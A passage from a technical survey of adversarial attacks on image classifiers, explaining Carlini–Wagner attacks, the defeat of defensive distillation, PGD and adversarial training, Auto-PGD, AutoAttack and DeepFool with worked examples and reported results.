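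With κ = 0, the push stops when the target's logit ties with the largest other logit. With a positive κ, it continues until the target's logit leads by κ, which gives the target class a higher probability. In the two-pixel example, κ = 0.5 raises the distance from 0.2 to 0.3. An attacker can use a larger κ to make an image more likely to fool a different network. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial images that also fooled the other rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. A lead of 20 makes the target's softmax probability nearly 500 million times that of the next most likely class.

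Restarts reduce the risk of stopping at a poor local minimum. The attacker draws random starting points from a ball centred on the original image, with a radius equal to the shortest successful distance so far, and runs descent from each. In the one-pixel network from the last section, descent from t = 0.5 stopped at 0.9 and missed the nearer boundary at 0.3. That distance is 0.4, so restarts begin between 0.1 and 0.9. Those below 0.4 lead to the nearer boundary, so each restart has a 37.5% chance of finding it, and ten restarts all miss it less than 1% of the time. In an image with thousands of pixels, the useful starting points may occupy a much smaller part of the ball.

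Stored images allow only whole brightness levels, so the attacker has to round. The boundary image (0.48, 0.46) corresponds to levels of 122.4 and 117.3. Rounding to 122 and 117 leaves the margin at zero, but levels of 123 and 117 would give a margin of 0.012 and undo the attack. When rounding spoils an image, Carlini and Wagner use a greedy search to repair it, changing one pixel value at a time. The search never failed in their tests. Most earlier work had ignored rounding, which did little harm when an attack moved every pixel by 0.1, or about 25 levels, but rounding matters for changes of one or two levels.

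### Changing as few pixels as possible

L0 distance counts the changed pixels, so it has no useful gradient. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) chose which pixels to change greedily, using the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). At each step, JSMA computes the derivative of every class's output with respect to every pixel. For each pair of pixels, α is the sum of the derivatives for the target class, and β is the sum for all other classes. Among pairs where brightening both pixels raises the target class's output (α > 0) and lowers the total output of the others (β < 0), JSMA picks the pair with the largest −αβ and sets both pixels to full brightness.

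Pairs work better than single pixels because one pixel can offset the other's unwanted effect. For example, a pixel with effects of 5 on the target and 0.1 on the other classes fails the test, and so does one with effects of −0.5 and −6. Together they have effects of 4.5 and −5.9, and pass. On MNIST, with a limit of 14.5% of the pixels, JSMA reached the chosen target 97.1% of the time and changed an average of 32 pixels when it succeeded. It can't undo a poor early choice because it never returns a pixel to its original value.

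Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction. It starts with every pixel free to change and removes them one at a time:

1. Run the L2 attack on the pixels that are still free.
2. Estimate how much each pixel's change contributed to lowering f, by multiplying the change by the gradient of f.
3. Return the pixel that contributed least to its original value and fix it there.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

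In the two-pixel example, the L2 solution changes the pixels by −0.12 and 0.16, which lowers the margin by 0.36 and 0.64 respectively. The attack fixes the first pixel because it lowers the margin less. The L2 attack then succeeds by raising the second pixel by 0.25. Fixing that pixel too would leave nothing to change, so the final L0 distance is 1. Ranking pixels only by the size of their change is simpler, but it gave L0 distances 1.5 times as large in Carlini and Wagner's tests. Their procedure guarantees only that it can't remove the next pixel on its list, so a different, smaller set of pixels may exist.

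To choose c, this attack starts from a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds. In the two-pixel example, c reaches 0.1024 after ten doublings, and the L2 attack succeeds.

Running a full L2 attack after every removal would be slow, so Carlini and Wagner start each run from the previous run's solution. This warm start is usually close to the new solution because only one more pixel is fixed. It makes the L0 attack about as fast as a single L2 run on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though the L0 attack remains much slower on ImageNet. The attack reuses solutions only for the same image.

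### Limiting the largest change

L∞ distance has a gradient almost everywhere, but gradient descent on it works poorly. The distance depends only on the largest change, so descent shrinks that change and does nothing to stop the others from growing. If two pixels have changes of 0.50 and 0.49, one step may turn these into 0.49 and 0.50, and the next may turn them back.

Carlini and Wagner replace the distance with a penalty on every change that exceeds a threshold τ:

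minimise c·f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds a solution with every change below τ, it lowers τ by 10% and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below τ. In the two-pixel example, the minimum L∞ distance is 1/7, or 0.143. If each round finds its exact optimum, the attack succeeds at τ = 0.150 and fails at τ = 0.135, so its answer is at most 5% too large. In general, 10% steps can leave the answer up to 11% above the best value the attack could have reached.

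### Results in 2016

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on 1,000 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The earlier attacks included DeepFool, an untargeted L2 attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear, and the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. The table gives each attack's average distance over its successes, followed by its success rate in brackets if it sometimes failed.

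| Distance and goal | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, easiest target | Carlini–Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2, any wrong class | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L0, random target | Carlini–Wagner | 16 | 13 | 410 |
| L0, random target | JSMA on logits | 56 | 58 | too costly to run |
| L∞, random target | Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| L∞, random target | Fast gradient sign | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
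| L∞, random target | Iterative gradient sign | 0.19 | 0.014 | 0.01 (99%) |

All three Carlini–Wagner attacks succeeded every time. They reduced the distance substantially for L0, and for L2 on the colour images, but less in the other cases. Carlini and Wagner say their L0 and L2 distances are two to ten times lower than the best earlier results, but on MNIST DeepFool's average L2 distance is only 1.55 times theirs. Under L∞, the iterative version of fast gradient sign, which takes many small steps, comes close to their attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

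JSMA failed on ImageNet because it compares all pairs of pixel values, which takes about 2³⁶ comparisons at every step for the network's 299 by 299 colour images. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed an average of 410 pixels per image on ImageNet, or about 0.5% of the image, compared with 16 pixels on MNIST, or about 2%.

They also report that they could give an ImageNet photograph any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one brightness level, or 0.004. That change matches their average for untargeted attacks, but their averages are higher for random targets (0.006, or roughly one and a half levels) and least likely targets (0.01, or roughly two and a half), so the claim seems too strong for an arbitrary label.

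Another test started from a black image and altered it until the network classified it as a chosen digit. When Papernot and colleagues did this with JSMA, people could clearly recognise the results for 0, 2, 3 and 5. None of the digits from Carlini and Wagner's attacks were recognisable, which suggests that JSMA added more of the digit than was needed to get the chosen classification.

### Running time

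Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact running times because they had optimised some of the programs more than others. They estimated that their L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, and said that no attack took more than a few minutes per image.

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, later timed the original programs on a PC with one consumer graphics card. They attacked 100 images from each dataset, using different networks from Carlini and Wagner's. The times below are in seconds per image. The targeted attacks used the next class in the list as the target.

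| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 20.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner L∞ | 51.2 | 225 | 211 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 68.8 | 367 | 608 |
| JSMA | 0.8 | 8.4 | not run |
| Fast gradient sign | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

At 608 seconds each, 100 photographs take almost 17 hours, while fast gradient sign needs two seconds for all of them. The three Carlini–Wagner attacks differ in speed partly because the L2 program could attack hundreds of images at once, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, and the L0 and L∞ programs couldn't. Attacking images in a batch uses the hardware more efficiently but passes no information between images.

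The L2 attack remained the standard for some time. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, still called it the most effective white-box attack for L2 distance, although their own method achieved comparable distances in as few as 100 iterations.

### The defeat of defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner designed their attacks to test defensive distillation, which looked like a strong defence at the time. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method trains two networks of the same design, both of which divide their logits by a temperature T before applying softmax during training. This makes the probabilities more even. The first network learns from the ordinary labels, and the second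 learns from the first one's probabilities, such as 60% for a 7 and 40% for a 1 for a badly written digit. After training, the second network runs at a temperature of 1.

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA on 100 images per dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes. The fall from 95% to 0.5% mentioned earlier was their result on MNIST at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the same temperature cut JSMA's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. They also found that distillation could shrink the gradients by a factor of up to 10³⁰, and took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to small changes. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against fast gradient sign.

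The gradients are tiny simply because the logits are large. During training, the network's logits are divided by 100, so it learns to make them about 100 times larger, and this division is dropped when the network is used. Carlini and Wagner measured the average total size of the logits as 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Multiplying the logits for cat, dog and fox by 100 gives 200, 100 and 10. The softmax probability of "dog" is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, close to the point where 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the gradient vanishes with it. As in the linear case, this scaling does not move the decision boundary.

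L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues used against distillation failed because they relied on the softmax output. L-BFGS worked again once Carlini and Wagner switched it to the logit-difference objective. Their own attack needs no adjustment because the search over c compensates for the scale of the logits. If the margin in the two-pixel example were 100 times larger, the critical value of c would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the search would end at the same image.

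The original JSMA also failed on distilled networks, even though it uses logits. Carlini and Wagner point out that it treats all logits as equally important. It may reject a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 because the pixel also raises a very unlikely class from −100 to −85, which has no effect on the prediction. They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the logits. But multiplying every logit by 100 leaves JSMA's ranking of pixel pairs unchanged, so the distilled network's logits must also differ in some way other than scale. Fast gradient sign still failed after the attacker divided the logits by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

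Small changes to JSMA were enough to break defensive distillation. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, a short paper before their main one, Carlini and Wagner (2016) divided the logits by T, took gradients through the softmax and scored single pixels instead of pairs. Against a distilled network, the modified attack reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed an average of 36 pixels. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed an average of 45 pixels, though they caution that they had tuned it for distilled networks.

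Distillation raised the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's main L2 attack needed for random targets from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the distance nearly doubled, although it remained very small. On MNIST, the distillation temperature had almost no correlation with the average L2 distance (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made older attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

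They also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by attacking an ordinary network with κ = 40. The resulting images fooled the distilled network almost every time. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledges that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a variant meant to correct its weaknesses.

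## Projected gradient descent and other fixed-budget attacks

Much of the computation in the Carlini–Wagner attack goes to finding the weight c that balances the penalty against the distortion. A fixed-budget attack has no such weight, and the simplest version needs only one gradient.

### The fast gradient sign method

Let G be the input gradient of the loss at x, with one entry G_i per pixel value. Close to x, the loss is roughly linear:

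L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ_i G_i δ_i

Under an L∞ budget, each δ_i can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The largest possible value of G_i δ_i is ε|G_i|, which the attacker gets by giving δ_i the size ε and the same sign as G_i. The exact maximiser of the linearised loss is therefore:

δ = ε · sign(G)

It raises the linearised loss by ε‖G‖₁. Pixel limits only narrow the range of each δ_i, so clipping the result to valid pixels still gives the exact maximiser.

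*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced this as the fast gradient sign method. It is exact for logistic regression, which is linear before its final squashing function. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% on images altered at ε = 0.25. At the same budget, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

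Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed to be fast rather than to produce a small perturbation. It moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, even if a tenth of that would be enough.

A single large step can also miss an adversarial image that lies closer. For example, suppose a one-pixel network has margin |t − 0.6| − 0.01, which two ReLUs can compute. An image at t = 0.5 has margin 0.09, which falls as the pixel brightens. With ε = 0.3, the fast gradient sign method jumps to t = 0.8, where the margin is 0.19, passing over the misclassified images between 0.59 and 0.61. Two steps of 0.05, with a new gradient for each, reach 0.6.

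### Taking several steps

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the sign step in small steps of one brightness level per pixel value and called this the basic iterative method. After every step they clipped the image to keep each pixel value within ε levels of the original and between 0 and 255. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 steps for a budget of 8 levels and 20 for a budget of 16.

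They compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The one-step method halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budget, 2 levels, but raising the budget to 32 levels reduced accuracy little further. The iterative method caused more errors than the one-step method at budgets below 48 levels, but larger budgets didn't make it more effective. The one-step method brought accuracy close to zero at 128 levels, but at that budget people couldn't recognise the pictures either.

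Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually adds a random starting point. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as L∞ PGD without one. Given a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps T, L∞ PGD works as follows:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to valid pixels.
2. Compute the gradient G of the loss at x + δ.
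3. Replace δ with δ + α · sign(G).
4. Project δ onto the budget by cutting every entry above ε down to ε and raising every entry below −ε to −ε.
5. Clip x + δ so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until T steps are complete, and return x + δ.

The method is called "descent" because it descends the negative of the loss. In the two-pixel example, x = (0.6, 0.3) and the margin is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 0.4. If the loss is the negative margin, sign(G) is (−1, 1) everywhere. The table shows the attack's steps with a step size of 0.04, starting from x itself.

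| Steps taken | δ with ε = 0.1 | Margin | δ with ε = 0.15 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04) | 0.72 | (−0.04, 0.04) | 0.72 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08) | 0.44 | (−0.08, 0.08) | 0.44 |
| 3 | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.30 | (−0.12, 0.12) | 0.16 |
| 4 | (−0.10, 0.10) | 0.30 | (−0.15, 0.15) | −0.05 |

With ε = 0.1, the projection shortens the third step and cancels the fourth. The attack stops at a margin of 0.3 and necessarily fails, because the minimum L∞ distance is 1/7, or about 0.143. With ε = 0.15, it succeeds on the fourth step. It does not then shrink the perturbation from 0.15 to 0.143, because any perturbation within the budget is equally acceptable.

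A random start makes no difference to the result here. For example, the attack with ε = 0.1 reaches the same corner after four steps when it starts from δ = (0.05, −0.06). A random start does help with the earlier one-pixel network with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.9, where small steps from t = 0.5 failed at ε = 0.3. It leads to the misclassified image at t = 0.2 one time in three, so ten independent runs all miss that image only 1.7% of the time.

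PGD is still widely used. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses it to attack models that answer questions about pictures.

### Steps and projections for other norms

The sign step is specific to L∞. For any norm, the steepest-ascent step is the perturbation of size α that raises the linearised loss most. The projection returns the perturbation within the budget that is nearest in Euclidean distance.

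| Norm | Steepest step of size α | Projection when δ exceeds ε | Step of 0.04 in the two-pixel example | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | α · sign(G) | cut each entry to the range −ε to ε | (−0.04, 0.04) | 0.28 |
| L2 | α · G / ‖G‖₂ | multiply δ by ε / ‖δ‖₂ | (−0.024, 0.032) | 0.20 |
| L1 | change only the pixel with the largest gradient, by α | shrink every entry by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the sizes add up to ε | (0, 0.04) | 0.16 |

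For L∞, projection and clipping both act on each pixel separately, so together they give the nearest image that satisfies both limits. For L2, clipping after projection keeps the image within the budget because it only moves pixels towards their original values, but the result may not be the nearest allowed image.

The L1 norm is harder for PGD because steepest ascent alters only one value per step. A common L1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12, and no pixel value can change by more than 1, so an attack has to alter at least 12 of the 3,072 values to use the whole budget. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) found PGD inefficient for this norm and proposed an alternative called SLIDE. It selects the pixels whose gradients are above a chosen percentile and moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.

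Croce and Hein (2021) showed in *Mind the Box* that the pixel limits partly justify this shortcut. A pixel cannot move past 0 or 1, so the best way to maximize a linear loss within an L1 budget of ε is to push the pixel with the largest gradient to its limit, then the next, and so on until the budget runs out. For random images and practical budgets, this changes more than 2ε pixel values on average, or more than 24 when ε is 12.

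The pixel limits also interfere with the projection. Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), the L1 budget is 0.4, and a step has produced δ = (0.5, 0.3). Projecting onto the budget takes 0.2 off each entry and gives (0.3, 0.1). Clipping then reduces the first entry to 0.1, because the pixel can't exceed 1. The result, (0.1, 0.1), uses only half the budget. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.3), which uses all of it.

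Earlier L1 versions of PGD projected and then clipped, so they couldn't reach some of the allowed images. Croce and Hein's exact projection takes about as long as the ordinary L1 projection. On two CIFAR-10 networks, it improved nearly every attack they tried it with.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues put PGD inside the training of a classifier. With θ for the network's weights, they wrote the goal of training as:

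min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the min-max formulation of adversarial training, the trainer runs the attack on the current network for each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps, so each update took eight forward and backward passes instead of one. They drew a new random start each time an image was reused, though some later methods start from the image's previous perturbation.

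The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so training on the altered images might not lower the worst-case loss. Danskin's theorem shows that it does if the loss is smooth and the attacker finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds here, since ReLUs have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The evidence that the method works comes from experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

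Training against a weak attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* trained on an equal mixture of clean and fast-gradient-sign images, which cut the error rate under that attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained on fast-gradient-sign images alone became robust only to the narrow set of perturbations that a single step produces, and had no robustness to PGD. This failure is now known as catastrophic overfitting. One-step training remains attractive because it takes little compute, and You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, list more than a dozen methods meant to prevent the failure.

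### What "universal first-order adversary" means

The formulation guarantees robustness only if the attacker solves the inner problem, which nobody can check directly on a deep network. Mądry and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in the restart experiment described earlier, where runs ended at different images with very similar losses. The end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped along the straight line between two end points but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

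From this they conjectured that a first-order attack, which uses only gradients (first derivatives) of the loss, won't find much better maxima than PGD does. In that sense they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every other gradient-based attack.

Results for an adversarially trained MNIST network show how much extra searching helps the attack. The perturbation budget was 0.3 under the L∞ norm, and the number of passes can be calculated from the number of steps and runs.

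| Attack | Passes per image | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 2 | 95.6% |
| PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | 80 | 94.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 80 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 200 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 runs | 1,600 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 runs | 4,000 | 89.3% |

Using fifty times as much computation as a single 40-step run lowered accuracy by another 3.9 percentage points. That fits the conjecture fairly well, since no run uncovered a large weakness. It also shows that runs with similar losses can have different outcomes, because a slightly higher loss can turn a correct answer into an error when an image is close to the decision boundary.

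On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels, the trained network's accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under fast gradient sign and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A 30-step version of PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss reduced accuracy to 46.8%.

The conjecture is weaker than the word "universal" suggests. Mądry and colleagues speak of "guaranteed" robustness, but they prove no bound on how far the loss PGD finds can fall below the true maximum. The conjecture also doesn't cover attackers who search without gradients. Training against a gradient-based attack can produce a network that resists the attack only by masking its gradients. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against gradient attacks in L1, L2 and L∞ together. It appeared robust under all three norms, but gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%.

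### Following a PGD run step by step

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack succeeded. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded what happened during the attack, using a small network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. One copy of the network was trained normally, and two were trained adversarially with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. For each copy, Durgule followed one 20-step PGD run, with a step size of ε/4, on each of 3,000 correctly classified images. Durgule measured robust accuracy with a separate attack, using three runs per image on the full test set of 10,000.

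| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets, which agrees with what Mądry and colleagues saw. The ordinary network misclassified most images after the first step, when the attack had moved each pixel by at most 0.025 from its random start. For these images, an attacker who needs only a wrong answer can skip the other 19 steps.

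Durgule also compared the directions of successive gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At the start of the attack, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at ε = 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at ε = 0.2. The second network was more robust at the larger budget but had less consistent gradients. This is evidence against using steady gradients as a sign of robustness, and it suggests that an attacker can learn rather little about that network from a single gradient.

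Durgule also concludes that loss curves don't reliably reveal robustness, but this seems less secure. It rests on the two adversarially trained networks, which ended their runs with similar average losses, 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies at ε = 0.2 differ by 60 points. Those runs used ε = 0.1, where the robust accuracies are 73% and 75%, so similar losses are expected.

The study recommends the step at which an image is first misclassified as a clearer measure. This certainly separates the ordinary network from the two adversarially trained ones. At ε = 0.1, though, about 85% and 89% of the images that those two networks classify correctly survive even the three-run attack, so most images have no such step to compare. All the results come from one dataset and one small network.

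### Choosing the step size automatically

PGD with a fixed step size can oscillate around a solution without reaching it. In the one-pixel network with margin |t − 0.6| − 0.01, an attack starting from t = 0.5 succeeds with steps of 0.05. With steps of 0.04, the pixel moves to 0.54 and 0.58, then alternates between 0.62 and 0.58. The margin never falls below 0.01, so more steps don't help. Halving the step at 0.58 moves the pixel to 0.60, and the attack succeeds.

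Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed the same kind of stagnation on real networks. With most fixed step sizes, the loss stopped rising after a few iterations, so the number of iterations was a poor indicator of an attack's strength. They also objected that ordinary PGD doesn't adapt to how many steps remain or whether recent steps have helped.

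Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε. Under L∞, a step that long carries a pixel from one end of its range to the other. Each later update combines 75% of a new projected gradient step with 25% of the previous move, which is a form of momentum, and then projects again. At fixed checkpoints the algorithm halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
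- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step, Auto-PGD returns to the best image it has found so far and continues from there. For a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first interval leaves time to explore the allowed images, and the shorter later ones let the search settle. The user chooses only the number of steps. A larger number stretches the whole schedule, and the loss then rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

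For L1, Croce and Hein also adapt how many pixel values change at each step, starting with a fifth of them and later changing fewer. A stronger variant spends the first 30% of its steps with a budget of 3ε, the next 30% with 2ε and the last 40% with ε. Each later phase starts from the previous phase's result, projected onto the smaller budget. This is a warm start, but like the ones in Carlini and Wagner's attacks, it carries information only between searches on the same image.

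### Replacing the cross-entropy loss

PGD normally maximises cross-entropy, whose gradient nearly vanishes when the classifier is very sure of the correct class. A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is small. But once 32-bit arithmetic rounds a gradient entry to exactly zero, its sign is zero too, and that pixel doesn't move. Large logits therefore stop PGD just as they stopped earlier attacks on defensive distillation.

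Croce and Hein showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every gradient entry was zero, and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack much more effective.

The negative margin avoids this particular problem, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that stays the same when someone multiplies all the logits by a positive constant or adds a constant to them, since neither operation changes the predicted class. They proposed the difference-of-logits ratio, or DLR:

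DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) is the largest logit and z_(3) the third largest. If the logits are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, and "cat" is the correct class, the DLR is −1.0/1.9, or about −0.53. Multiplying every logit by 100 raises the margin from 1 to 100 but leaves the DLR unchanged. The DLR lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right, and becomes positive once the classifier is wrong. It needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on the two-pixel example.

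A targeted version replaces the numerator with z_y − z_t, where t is the target class. The denominator also has to change, because if the target had the third-largest logit, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the loss would stay at −1, with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein therefore use the largest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-largest as the denominator.

They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. The table gives the average robust accuracy over the networks, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

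| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Negative margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by four to five points, while the automatic step size lowered it by one or two. The choice of loss mattered more, at least when the baseline was a PGD attack with a reasonable step size. The averages for DLR and the negative margin are close, but on individual networks the negative margin did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

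Auto-PGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy loss, 37 with the negative margin and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions had defences that made gradients unhelpful. PGD did best on these with a fixed step of 2ε, which Croce and Hein compare to an informed random search.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

No single attack worked on every defence, so Croce and Hein combined four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. It succeeds on an image if any of the four finds an adversarial example within ε.

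| Attack | What it uses | What it looks for | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | gradients | any wrong class within ε | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | gradients | a chosen wrong class within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Targeted FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack | gradients | the nearest image in a chosen wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
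| Square Attack | output scores only | any wrong class within ε | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, these are all the wrong classes. The two Auto-PGD attacks together take 2,000 passes per image. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence rather than the strongest possible attack. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models.

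The components have different weaknesses. On one CIFAR-10 defence, which made the classifier's output discontinuous, FAB failed on every image, while Square Attack, which searches at random without using gradients, cut accuracy from 79% to 20%. On another defence, Square Attack left accuracy at 71%, while Auto-PGD with cross-entropy cut it to 2%. Square Attack was the strongest of the four on eight of nine MNIST networks and tied with targeted DLR for strongest on the other. On one of the nine, which Mądry and colleagues had trained against PGD, Square Attack cut accuracy to 88.6%, while both versions of Auto-PGD cut it only to 90.6%.

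FAB searches for the closest point on the decision boundary, and its result counts if the distance is within the budget ε. It is the only one of the four attacks that doesn't use ε during the search.

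## Minimum-norm attacks that follow the decision boundary

FAB is one of several attacks that look for the nearest adversarial image without Carlini and Wagner's long search over c. The search is hard to shorten because no single value of c suits every image. When Rony and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000, and adversarially trained networks often needed higher values than ordinary ones.

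The faster attacks replace c with a quantity they update at every step, such as the estimated distance to the boundary or a radius that depends on whether the last image fooled the classifier.

### DeepFool

For a linear margin g with weight vector w, the shortest L2 perturbation that reaches the boundary is:

δ = −g(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply this formula to a network by treating it as linear around the current image:

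1. Compute the margin and its gradient at the current image.
2. Move to the nearest point where the linear approximation gives a margin of zero.
3. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise repeat from the new image.

With several classes, DeepFool moves to the nearest of the linearised boundaries. Versions for other norms use the dual norm, as in the linear formula for r(x).

The two-pixel example has x = (0.6, 0.3), a margin of 1 and w = (3, −4), so the formula gives δ = (−0.12, 0.16). DeepFool reaches the exact minimum, at a distance of 0.2, in one step. To make sure the image crosses the boundary, DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which raises the distance to 0.204 and lowers the margin to −0.02.

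Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that DeepFool also converged quickly on real networks, usually in fewer than three steps. On one MNIST network it took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with over four seconds for the L-BFGS attack, and its perturbations were about 20% shorter on average.

DeepFool can return a larger perturbation than necessary when the boundary bends. Suppose the two-pixel margin has an extra term, 4·ReLU(x₂ − 0.4), so that brightening the second pixel beyond 0.4 no longer helps the attacker. The first step still leads to (0.48, 0.46), but the margin there is now 0.24. The gradient at that point is (3, 0), so the second step darkens only the first pixel and ends on the boundary at (0.40, 0.46), a distance of 0.256 from the original. The nearest boundary point is the corner at (0.40, 0.40), which is 0.224 from the original. DeepFool's perturbation is 15% too long because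 its second step minimizes the distance from the new image, not from the original.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method is greedy and not guaranteed to reach the minimum, though they believed its perturbations were good approximations. In later tests by Rony and colleagues, a software library's version of DeepFool, run for up to 100 steps, fooled an ordinary MNIST network on only 75.4% of the digits. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, its average distance was 4.96, compared with 1.84 for Rony and colleagues' own attack.

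### Fast Adaptive Boundary

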